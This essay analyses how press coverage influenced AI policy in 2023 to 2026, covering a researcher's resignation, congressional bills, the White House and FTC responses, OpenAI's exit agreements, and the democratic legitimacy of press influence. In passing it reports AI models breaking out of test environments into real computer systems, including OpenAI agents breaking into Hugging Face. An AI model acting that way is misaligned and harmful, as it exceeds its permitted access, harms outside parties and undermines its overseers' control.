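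That may be true of the final votes in September, but not of the bill's origin. Crediting Reuters with part of the law would require evidence that legislators added or strengthened a provision after 14 August. New York had already enacted safeguards for AI companions in May 2025, so a state could pass such rules without the Meta story.

The stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm. It also reached Newsom's desk after the Reuters investigation, but he vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Coverage may have helped both bills through the legislature, but it didn't stop the governor from choosing the one with lighter duties.

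Congress had done less by the following year. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups was still telling the Senate that "additional child chatbot safety requirements" deserved its attention.

### From a post on X to the front page

The events of 2026 began in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The companies also paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, the Associated Press reported. The announcements made news, but the rush of calls for action in Congress came only after Coxon's posts on 8 September.

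Those posts spread on X before the press took them up. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, links to the main posts, and X builds the time of posting into each post's number, so it is possible to work out the order of events:

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, about 8:05 pm | Coxon announces his resignation |
| About 9:25 pm | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agrees with him |
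| 9 September, 3:33 am | The Next Web publishes Stanciuc's report |
| About 7 am | Representative Lori Trahan calls on Congress to act |
| About 11:15 am | Senator Bernie Sanders promises a bill |

The announcement had more than 115 million views by that evening, according to Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

At least one news report therefore came before the first responses from Congress, but only by a few hours, and it was on a technology site. Trahan and Sanders or their staff could easily have seen the post itself. The first Associated Press story can't have prompted Sanders, because it already quoted him. Press coverage more plausibly influenced what came later. Coxon appeared on ABC's Sunday politics programme on 13 September, and by then the story had led the national news for days. That same day and again two days later, House Speaker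 Mike Johnson, who opposed a slowdown, dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. Coverage hadn't persuaded him, but he was talking about the subject.

### What Coxon's career adds to his warning

Bode stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, while the Associated Press and The News International wrote of three years. Both figures are right, because the three years cover his work at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

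ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He had helped build the kind of system he was warning about, though he hadn't specialised in making it safe.

Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, and that he still had equity in OpenAI. That equity would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. This makes a financial motive less likely, though it doesn't make his forecast right.

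He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. In the Meta case, Reuters had a document that showed what the company had approved, whereas Coxon mostly offered a judgement about the future, backed by his experience and by Hubinger's agreement. An official who wanted to act on the Meta story could demand records or threaten to sue, but Coxon had no hidden document to demand.

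### What else happened that week

Coxon's resignation was one of several reasons to think about advanced AI that week. On the day he resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. A few days earlier, Anthropic had used Claude to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. Deutscher also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly expressed concern the Sunday before about the pace of progress.

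The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed calls for a slowdown, according to a Newsroom America summary, *NPR Reports AI Safety Debate Becomes Political Flashpoint Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Campaigners were also pressing the Senate. The letter that ARI published on 16 September, backed by at least 18 organisations, asked for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. It cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". It didn't mention the amount of coverage, but the organisations behind it presumably knew that senators had been reading about both.

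Lawmakers had known about the incidents for weeks, so the incidents alone don't explain the timing. The resignation is the most obvious explanation for why lawmakers paid more attention in early September. But the post, the reply from a senior colleague, the statements by chief executives and the press coverage came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

### The bills before Congress

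Most of the proposals that lawmakers promoted in September predated the resignation. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte had released a draft in early June, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its first co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan therefore had a bill ready when Coxon's post appeared, much like the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon described.

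Eleven AI bills had also cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Proposal | Before 8 September | By 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Public draft in June, introduced in July | Trahan has a revised version, without Obernolte |
| Thune–Klobuchar | Builds on a bill from the previous Congress | No agreed text by late September |
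| Hawley–Blumenthal, on government testing | First introduced in 2025 | Sponsors have pressed for a vote |
| Sanders–Casar, to ban superintelligence | Sanders has called for regulation, but has no such bill | Introduced in September |
| MONITOR | No bill | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI | No bill | Discussion draft |

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still drafting one of these bills and hadn't released it, and that Senator Ted Cruz was working on it with them. Three days earlier, The News International had made the widely repeated but incorrect claim that Cruz had become a co-sponsor, and had presented this as a result of Coxon's resignation. The resignation didn't bring Thune and Klobuchar together, because they had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous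 Congress.

Those talks drew attention quickly but had produced no agreement by the end of September. Two days after the resignation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill, and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

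Other senators tried faster routes. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The bill would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, for a bill requiring an AI kill switch that companies would control. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said that a wider AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms. The following week, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described another measure, which would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules on some AI companies.

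On 15 September, a week into the news wave, Republican senators held their regular policy luncheon, and several told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth. They had made public statements about the subject but had spent little time on it in private. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal that was going to get a vote, and pointed to other priorities and the tight timetable.

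By December the proposals were stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
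| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release a model |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability for harm to others, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act can be compared before and after September. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The bill's July summary stressed transparency, audits and incident reports. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place and includes the power to block models. The bill may have changed because months of attention made tougher rules acceptable. The midterm elections could also explain the change, since Democrats won control of Congress and many of them had opposed overriding the states. Trahan also no longer had Obernolte as a formal partner, so she had less reason to include what Republicans wanted.

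Companies tried to change the text in the other direction. The draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. None of the three December bills follows the draft's approach to state laws, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't get what it wanted, at least in the bills that were public by then.

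The Sanders–Casar bill went furthest. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026) says the bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a new federal department. Sanders had promised the bill the morning after Coxon's post, which makes it the clearest case of a proposal that followed the news quickly. It is also an outlier, since neither party's leaders supported a pause. Johnson ruled out a moratorium because he thought it would give China the lead.

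None of these bills was law by 4 December. Unlike FRONTIER and MONITOR, the SAFE AI draft had a backer from each party, but one Republican's support is far from enough for a majority. Even if Congress passed the draft immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### The White House and China

President Trump first tried to end the discussion by calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, but that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House.

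The meeting led to a symbolic government action. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration announced an accord with the industry the same day, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

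The Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By December the force had given the developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's system of approval before release would in effect turn the administration's existing practice into law. If so, Trump, who had dismissed the danger in September, was exercising more control over new models by December than Congress had ever authorised by a specific law. A later president could drop both the audits and the approvals, because neither rests on a new statute.

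It is hard to say how much of this came from coverage. Trump's posts calling the story a hoax show that he knew about it, but he may have changed course because of the company leaders he met, his advisers, security concerns, or the coming election. His own account of his motives wouldn't settle the question, since he had an obvious reason not to attribute the change to a story he had dismissed.

The talks with China also passed the timing test. NPR reported that the safety debate had gained momentum after Coxon quit and was on the agenda for Trump's September meeting with President Xi Jinping. Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026) that the US afterwards announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails"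 were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

Both governments had reasons to talk before the news wave. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A presidential summit also takes far longer to arrange than the two weeks between the resignation and the meeting. Coverage could have moved AI safety up the agenda, but it didn't cause the summit. A spoken agreement on guardrails is not binding, but the incident channel could matter if the two countries use it to warn each other.

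### The three cases compared

| Test | Britain, 2023 | Meta's chatbots, 2025 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did coverage come first? | Before the summit and the institute, but after the taskforce | Before the federal investigation and hearing, but after the California bill | Before most calls for action, but after the first FRONTIER bill |
| Do officials cite it? | Sunak mentioned the reports and quoted the extinction statement | Hawley and the attorneys general relied on what Reuters had exposed | Sanders and Trahan responded to Coxon's post, and Trump attacked the warnings |
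| What else pushed the same way? | GPT-4, advisers, companies, the G7 and Sunak's own ambitions | Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and existing state bills | AI incidents, company leaders, campaigners, new AI results and the election |
| Symbolic result | The Bletchley Declaration | Letters, a hearing and a federal bill | Speeches, bills, a new name for AI and a US–China dialogue |
| Substantive result | An institute with a budget but no legal powers | A California law that was already under way | Federal deadlines and release checks, but no new law by 4 December |
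| How likely is it that coverage mattered? | Likely for the subject of the summit, unclear for the institute | Very likely for the investigation, plausible for the law's final votes | Likely for the rush of attention, unclear for the stronger bills and the White House's change of course |

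## When publicity does the work of law

Bad publicity can change what a company does even when no government acts. OpenAI dropped a threat to its former employees' shares in May 2024, six days after the news site Vox exposed it. But such pressure works best on practices that are easy to give up, so it is a weak defence against the most serious AI risks. Publicity can also lead officials to use existing laws. Florida's attorney general cited a news story when asking a court to restrain OpenAI, but no public evidence links press coverage to the start of the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation.

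### How exposure hurts a company

A publicity sanction is the harm a company suffers when its conduct becomes known, apart from any legal penalty. Customers may switch to a rival, employees may leave, investors may pay less for shares, and regulators may start asking questions. These harms can add to one another. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 while it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Investors therefore learned of the inquiry while they were deciding what the shares were worth.

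AI companies have particular reason to worry about their staff because they compete to hire the same researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he said, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. He thought customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in this account because it supports his case for running a safety-minded company at the frontier of AI.

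A company has a financial reason to change when it expects to lose more from bad publicity than from changing. For example, if a news story led 20 researchers to leave and each cost $2 million to replace, the company would lose $40 million. It would then have a financial reason to delete a contract clause that earns nothing, but not to hold back a model that would earn $500 million.

The damage to a company's reputation also depends on whom it harmed. Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that when American companies misstated their accounts, the damage to their reputation cost shareholders more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that the loss in market value was about as large as the legal penalties, so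 little or none of it could be attributed to reputation. Investors who have been misled expect to be misled again, but people who live near a polluted river may never have bought anything from the polluter and so may have no business to withdraw.

Many AI risks are more like pollution. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone who used ChatGPT for homework lost nothing and had no personal reason to switch. Extinction would kill customers too, but a single customer barely changes the risk by canceling a subscription.

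### Evidence from Russia and from American workplaces

The best-known study of publicity as a substitute for law is *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008). It examined abuses of shareholders by Russian companies between 1999 and 2002, when courts and regulators there gave shareholders little protection. A company was more likely to reverse an abuse if the British and American press covered it.

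Reporters may prefer stories about abuses that are already close to being reversed, so simply comparing covered and uncovered abuses could mislead. The researchers instead used Hermitage, a Moscow investment fund that lobbied foreign reporters to write about companies whose shares it owned. Its holdings at the start of the period helped predict which later abuses got coverage, so they could be used much as Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics to isolate the effect of news on disaster relief.

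The study's weak point is its assumption that Hermitage worked only through the press. Shareholders can also sue, vote against managers and complain to officials, and Hermitage did more than talk to reporters. If those efforts helped, the study overstates the press's influence.

Even so, Dyck and colleagues concluded that coverage worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act. A Russian company that sold only at home and needed no foreign investment had less to fear from damaging coverage in the *Financial Times*. The stories also followed the interests of Hermitage, a fund rich enough to investigate companies and brief reporters, while workers at the same companies had no comparable organization acting for them.

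Publicity can also make companies obey a law that already exists. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose proposed fines exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below that amount, which were similar except for the press release. A single release improved safety compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers who read about a fined rival already had rules to follow and knew that an inspector could visit them next, so the study didn't measure what publicity would do without a law behind it.

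### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox's Kelsey Piper reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or to admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring.

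OpenAI changed its position in less than a week:

| Date in May 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Vox publishes its first report |
| Saturday 18 | Chief executive Sam Altman apologises on X |
| Wednesday 22 | Staff question executives at a company meeting, and Vox publishes leaked documents |
| Thursday 23 | OpenAI tells former employees that they will keep their equity |

In his apology, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. The second Vox report made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. According to Gizmodo, the report drew on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that allowed OpenAI to take back equity.

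In the memo that followed, OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Quartz noted an exception for agreements in which the promise was mutual.

OpenAI apologised for the practice Vox had described and withdrew it within days, even though no new law or court order required it to. This is strong evidence that the exposure mattered. Altman said staff had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. If so, the coverage may only have sped up the change for people leaving in future, but it still seems to explain why OpenAI released people who had already signed.

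Several things made the pressure unusually effective. Vox had documents, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss the story as a misunderstanding. The people under threat were former colleagues of the staff OpenAI most needed to keep, and any current employee could face the same threat. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes executives answering questions about the contract at the company meeting the day before the reversal. OpenAI also gave up only a threat, since it said it had never used the power to cancel equity.

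The story affected a competitor too. In July 2024, Anthropic said that some of its severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company, and that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

The damage to Altman's reputation outlasted the news coverage. Eleven months later, while he was still chief executive, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. By then, Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

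### When exposure changes little

In June 2025, two non-profit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of evidence about OpenAI's leadership, governance and attitude to safety. According to Nolan (2025), the watchdogs drew on legal documents, earlier news stories and insiders' accounts, and called for ethical leadership and public accountability. Among other things, they objected to OpenAI's plan to remove the cap on its investors' profits.

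OpenAI removed the limit anyway when it finished restructuring that October. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won conditions on safety and on the non-profit parent's control of the business, but they had legal power over OpenAI as a charity and had begun negotiating with it before the Files came out.

It was harder for the Files to change OpenAI's behavior than it had been for Vox. They repeated much that was already public, and no single edit to a contract would have satisfied the people who compiled them. Keeping the profit limit could also have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, because its investor SoftBank could cut a planned investment by that much if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. Investors are supposed to be among those who punish companies for bad publicity, but here they had a reason to reward what the critics opposed.

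A later decision by OpenAI is harder to classify. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that on 28 September 2026 the company halted the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in safety tests. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents. The test results alone could explain the decision, but a company can ignore a bad result more easily without public scrutiny.

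### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) described the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development. If publicity caused the delay, it led a company to do something much more expensive than change an exit contract.

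Amodei gave a different reason in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft before it began. He also wrote that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively".

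His denial covers incidents but not publicity. Even without a new incident, Anthropic could have worried about what recruits, customers and future shareholders would think after three months of warnings, some from its own staff. Anthropic may also have delayed to earn good publicity, since Amodei believes a reputation for responsible behaviour attracts talent.

But the timing is the only evidence for either explanation, and it fits Amodei's explanation just as well. He had argued for a slower pace in September and could have been doing what he recommended. Internal records showing when Anthropic first discussed a delay and what its executives said about press coverage at the time would be much better evidence. Until someone sees them, the delay shouldn't count as a success for publicity.

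### Publicity that sets existing law in motion

A news story can also give officials a reason to use powers they already have. Florida is the best-documented example. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under laws on product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). On 28 September, he asked the court for a temporary injunction. His request cited the Axios story, published two days earlier, about tens of thousands of incidents (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

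The lawsuit was almost four months old when the story appeared, so the story can't have started it, but it gave Uthmeier new material. That material was weaker than it sounds, because Walker and Lotz also report that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. A judge would also normally want company records or testimony, not a reporter's summary of them.

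The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has the power to demand such records. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It also planned to make executives testify.

This didn't require an AI law, because the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, they can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. This probably explains the interest in marketing, because an advertisement calling a model safe could become evidence against a company whose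 own staff were recording failures at the time. One drawback is that the FTC has less to compare with a company's conduct when the company promises little about safety.

Coxon's resignation and the coverage of it could not have led to the investigation, which had already begun. Walker reports that it started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also dates the start to the summer, and the agency declined to say more about it.

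Coverage could still have affected what the FTC asked for in October, since the subpoenas covered incidents that the press had been writing about for weeks. But the FTC has not said that it did, and the published reports contain no such claim. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, distrusted the warnings. According to Walker, he said AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. He may have investigated the companies in response to their own publicity.

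The investigation in turn led to more coverage, as the *New York Post* broke the news on 30 September and other outlets followed. Such headlines can hurt a company long before the FTC decides whether it did anything wrong. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though it can seek fines if the company later breaks a settlement order. The publicity may therefore be the larger penalty at first.

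### Publicity compared with a statute

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with part of the problem that Vox exposed. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. The table compares this rule with the publicity about OpenAI's exit agreements.

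| Point of comparison | Publicity in May 2024 | SB 53's rule on reporting risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | OpenAI, because the story was about it | Every developer of models above a set level of computing power |
| Is the standard known in advance? | No, OpenAI found out how people would react when they did | Yes, the legislature published it |
| Proof | Documents that satisfied a reporter and her editors | Evidence that satisfies a court |
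| Appeal | A reply, a request for a correction, or a defamation suit if the story is false | A higher court |
| Penalty | Lost trust and possibly lost staff, with no set limit | A court order, and possibly the employee's legal costs |
| Duration | As long as people remember and care | Until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down |
| Who can change the standard | Nobody in particular, since it depends on what editors print and how people react | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding it |

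The statute is clearly better on most of these points, but publicity was faster and in one respect went further. SB 53 protects reports to authorities and managers, but it doesn't give a former researcher the right to criticise an employer on X, which OpenAI's reversal allowed. Legislators have to define in advance which employees and disclosures to protect, whereas a reporter can write about any contract that seems unfair, even if it is legal.

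Publicity works quickly, so a company can lose staff and customers over a wrong story before anyone prints a correction. No judge decides whether the punishment fits what the company did. Courts are slower. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's complaint had to set out which statute gave the court jurisdiction and why the case belonged in Highlands County before a judge could consider whether ChatGPT was dangerous, and nearly four months later he was still asking for a temporary order.

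Publicity and law can also work together. OpenAI made its promise to former employees in response to bad press, but a written release can be legally binding, so they don't have to rely on Vox continuing to cover the story. Amodei wants something similar for Anthropic's voluntary measures, which his November essay calls first steps towards a framework he hopes to formalise. Until then, Anthropic can drop them whenever it decides that the damage to its reputation is acceptable.

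## Whether press influence over AI policy is democratically legitimate

Nobody elects editors, so their influence over AI policy needs some other justification. How strong that justification must be depends on what they do. Reuters raised an issue when it published Meta's chatbot rules. A newspaper that calls for a pause in AI development goes further by arguing for a particular policy. Some people think Congress is too slow to act and hope that public pressure will make companies stop training large models. If that happened, publicity would replace a decision by elected officials.

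The press has a strong democratic claim to raise issues. It also has a good claim to argue for particular answers, as long as people who disagree can reply. Its claim to replace elected bodies is weak, even in an emergency.

A decision is democratically legitimate if people have reason to accept it because of how officials reached it and who could take part, even if they think it is a mistake.

### Keeping issues off the agenda

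In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that political scientists usually studied who won when a council or legislature made a decision, and overlooked the power of people who can keep a threatening issue from coming up.

One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples came from New Haven, Connecticut, where the political scientist Robert Dahl had found that a citizens' commission neither proposed policies to the mayor nor vetoed his. Dahl concluded that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might be so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose. They added that people can dominate a city without knowing it, because nobody has seriously challenged them.

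An editor can have this kind of power over AI policy. An editor who turns down a story about welfare software because it looks dull probably doesn't think she has used any power, but her decision makes a bill on the subject less likely. Officials can also skip a question without noticing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many state leaders consider how they will use an AI system before deciding whether they should use it at all.

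Critics object that the theory is hard to test. If an issue is missing from the agenda, someone powerful may have kept it off, or few people may have cared. Matthew Crenson investigated this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar pollution. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, although the company had said very little on the subject. Researchers could similarly compare towns near planned data centres that have a local newspaper with those that don't.

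The theory also supports a defence of the press. AI companies can keep issues off the agenda by keeping information secret, as Meta did with its chatbot rules until Reuters obtained them. An outlet that publishes such a document reduces the company's power to do this. An editor who rejects a story has less power than a company that hides the facts, because other outlets can still run the story.

### Dahl's committee of property owners

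In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) lists five conditions for a democratic process: everyone can make their views known, votes count equally, people can learn about the alternatives, the members control the agenda, and nearly all adults are included. To explain the agenda condition, he imagines an association whose largest property owners want to win every time. Because they can't openly ask for extra votes, they propose that members may discuss and vote only on matters that an executive committee has put on the agenda, and that only they may sit on the committee. Everyone would still have an equal vote, but the association would never act against the largest owners' interests.

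In *Agenda Democracy*, Carpenter (2023) quotes Dahl's stricter 1989 version, in which only the people may decide how issues reach the agenda. Media owners look uncomfortably like the committee. They are few, rich and unelected, and they help decide what legislators discuss.

A simple example shows how much power such a committee would have. Suppose a legislature has three equally large groups, and each ranks three options for AI:

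| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who fear extinction | Pause | Audits | No new law |
| Members who want modest rules | Audits | No new law | Pause |
| Members who think audits would only protect big companies | No new law | Pause | Audits |

Two of the three groups prefer a pause to audits, two prefer audits to no new law, and two prefer no new law to a pause. Every option therefore loses to one of the others. If the chair puts audits against no new law and then puts the winner against a pause, the pause wins. If the chair starts with a pause against audits, the pause wins that vote but then loses to no new law. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results, even though every member votes freely.

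The press doesn't have this power. An editor can't choose the order of votes or stop a member of Congress from introducing a bill. Carpenter distinguishes agendas that exclude an issue outright, as the property owners' committee can, from those that only make it less likely to come up. A newspaper's front page can only affect how likely an issue is to come up.

Dahl's own theory also requires an independent press, since he says later in the same book that a democratic country needs sources of information that neither the government nor any other single political group controls. He also says that citizens control the agenda mainly through elections, by voting out officials who ignore their concerns. Voters can't do that if they never hear what the officials ignored. His argument is therefore a good objection to a single owner controlling most of the news, but not to the press as a whole.

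Carpenter adds that restricting an agenda isn't undemocratic in itself, since no agenda can include everything. He suggests asking how far the agenda is from the one people want, whether those it leaves out can challenge it, and whether the gap lasts. The coverage of September 2026 does badly on the first question, because voters ranked AI well below the cost of living. But a warning is meant to change people's priorities, so there will always be some gap at first. The coverage does better on the second question. Critics who thought that the focus on extinction was crowding out present harms published their objections in national outlets within days, though people harmed by faulty software had a much smaller chance of being heard.

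### Influence that nobody voted for

Another objection starts from political equality. Every citizen has one vote, but the owner of a television network can reach millions of people every evening. Dahl warns that when some members of a group have more opportunity than others to express their views, their policies are more likely to prevail. Landauer (2023) writes in *Demos (a)kurios?* that the ancient Greeks thought democracy required ordinary citizens to make decisions and the power to set the agenda to be widely shared. In Athens, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot prepared the assembly's business, whereas newsrooms do not choose their editors by lot.

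The best reply comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished impact from influence in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). Impact is the difference people make by their own vote, and influence is the difference they make by persuading others. Dworkin thought democracy should aim for equal impact but not equal influence. Martin Luther King, for example, had far more influence than most Americans, and the only way to make their influence equal would have been to stop people from listening to him.

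But this reply works better for writers than for owners. King had to persuade people, while a billionaire can buy a newspaper whose readers already trust it. Dworkin himself thought influence from unjust wealth is unfair. The equality objection is therefore strongest when it concerns how someone got a large audience, and this applies equally to AI companies and to the charities that pay for reporters.

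Jacob Coxon's case is a useful test of whether press influence violates political equality. He owned no newspaper and had no vote in Congress, but for a week he had more influence over AI policy than nearly any other private citizen. He gained it by resigning from Anthropic and giving a warning that a senior colleague confirmed. Anyone could reply to him, and the president did. It is hard to object to his influence on grounds of political equality, except perhaps that an ordinary worker with an equally serious warning would have been ignored.

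### Dewey's reply to Lippmann

Walter Lippmann doubted that the public could govern through the news. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he compared the press to the beam of a searchlight, which moves restlessly from one episode to another and never shows the whole scene. He wanted independent experts to prepare the facts for officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that ordinary citizens can't master most issues and can, at best, notice a crisis and support one group of insiders against another.

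The philosopher John Dewey agreed with much of this analysis but rejected the proposed solution. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as everyone affected by other people's dealings seriously enough that someone needs to manage the consequences. A contract between OpenAI and a customer is private, for example, but it creates a public if the resulting system breaks into a third company's computers. Dewey argued that the people affected have to help identify the problem, just as the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches even though a shoemaker may know best how to fix it. He also warned that experts cut off from everyone else become a class with interests of their own.

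The press has a democratic role because it can tell people who don't know one another that they share a problem, and tell experts what that problem is. Parents whose children had used chatbots became a public in Dewey's sense when they learned from lawsuits and news reports that other families had similar experiences.

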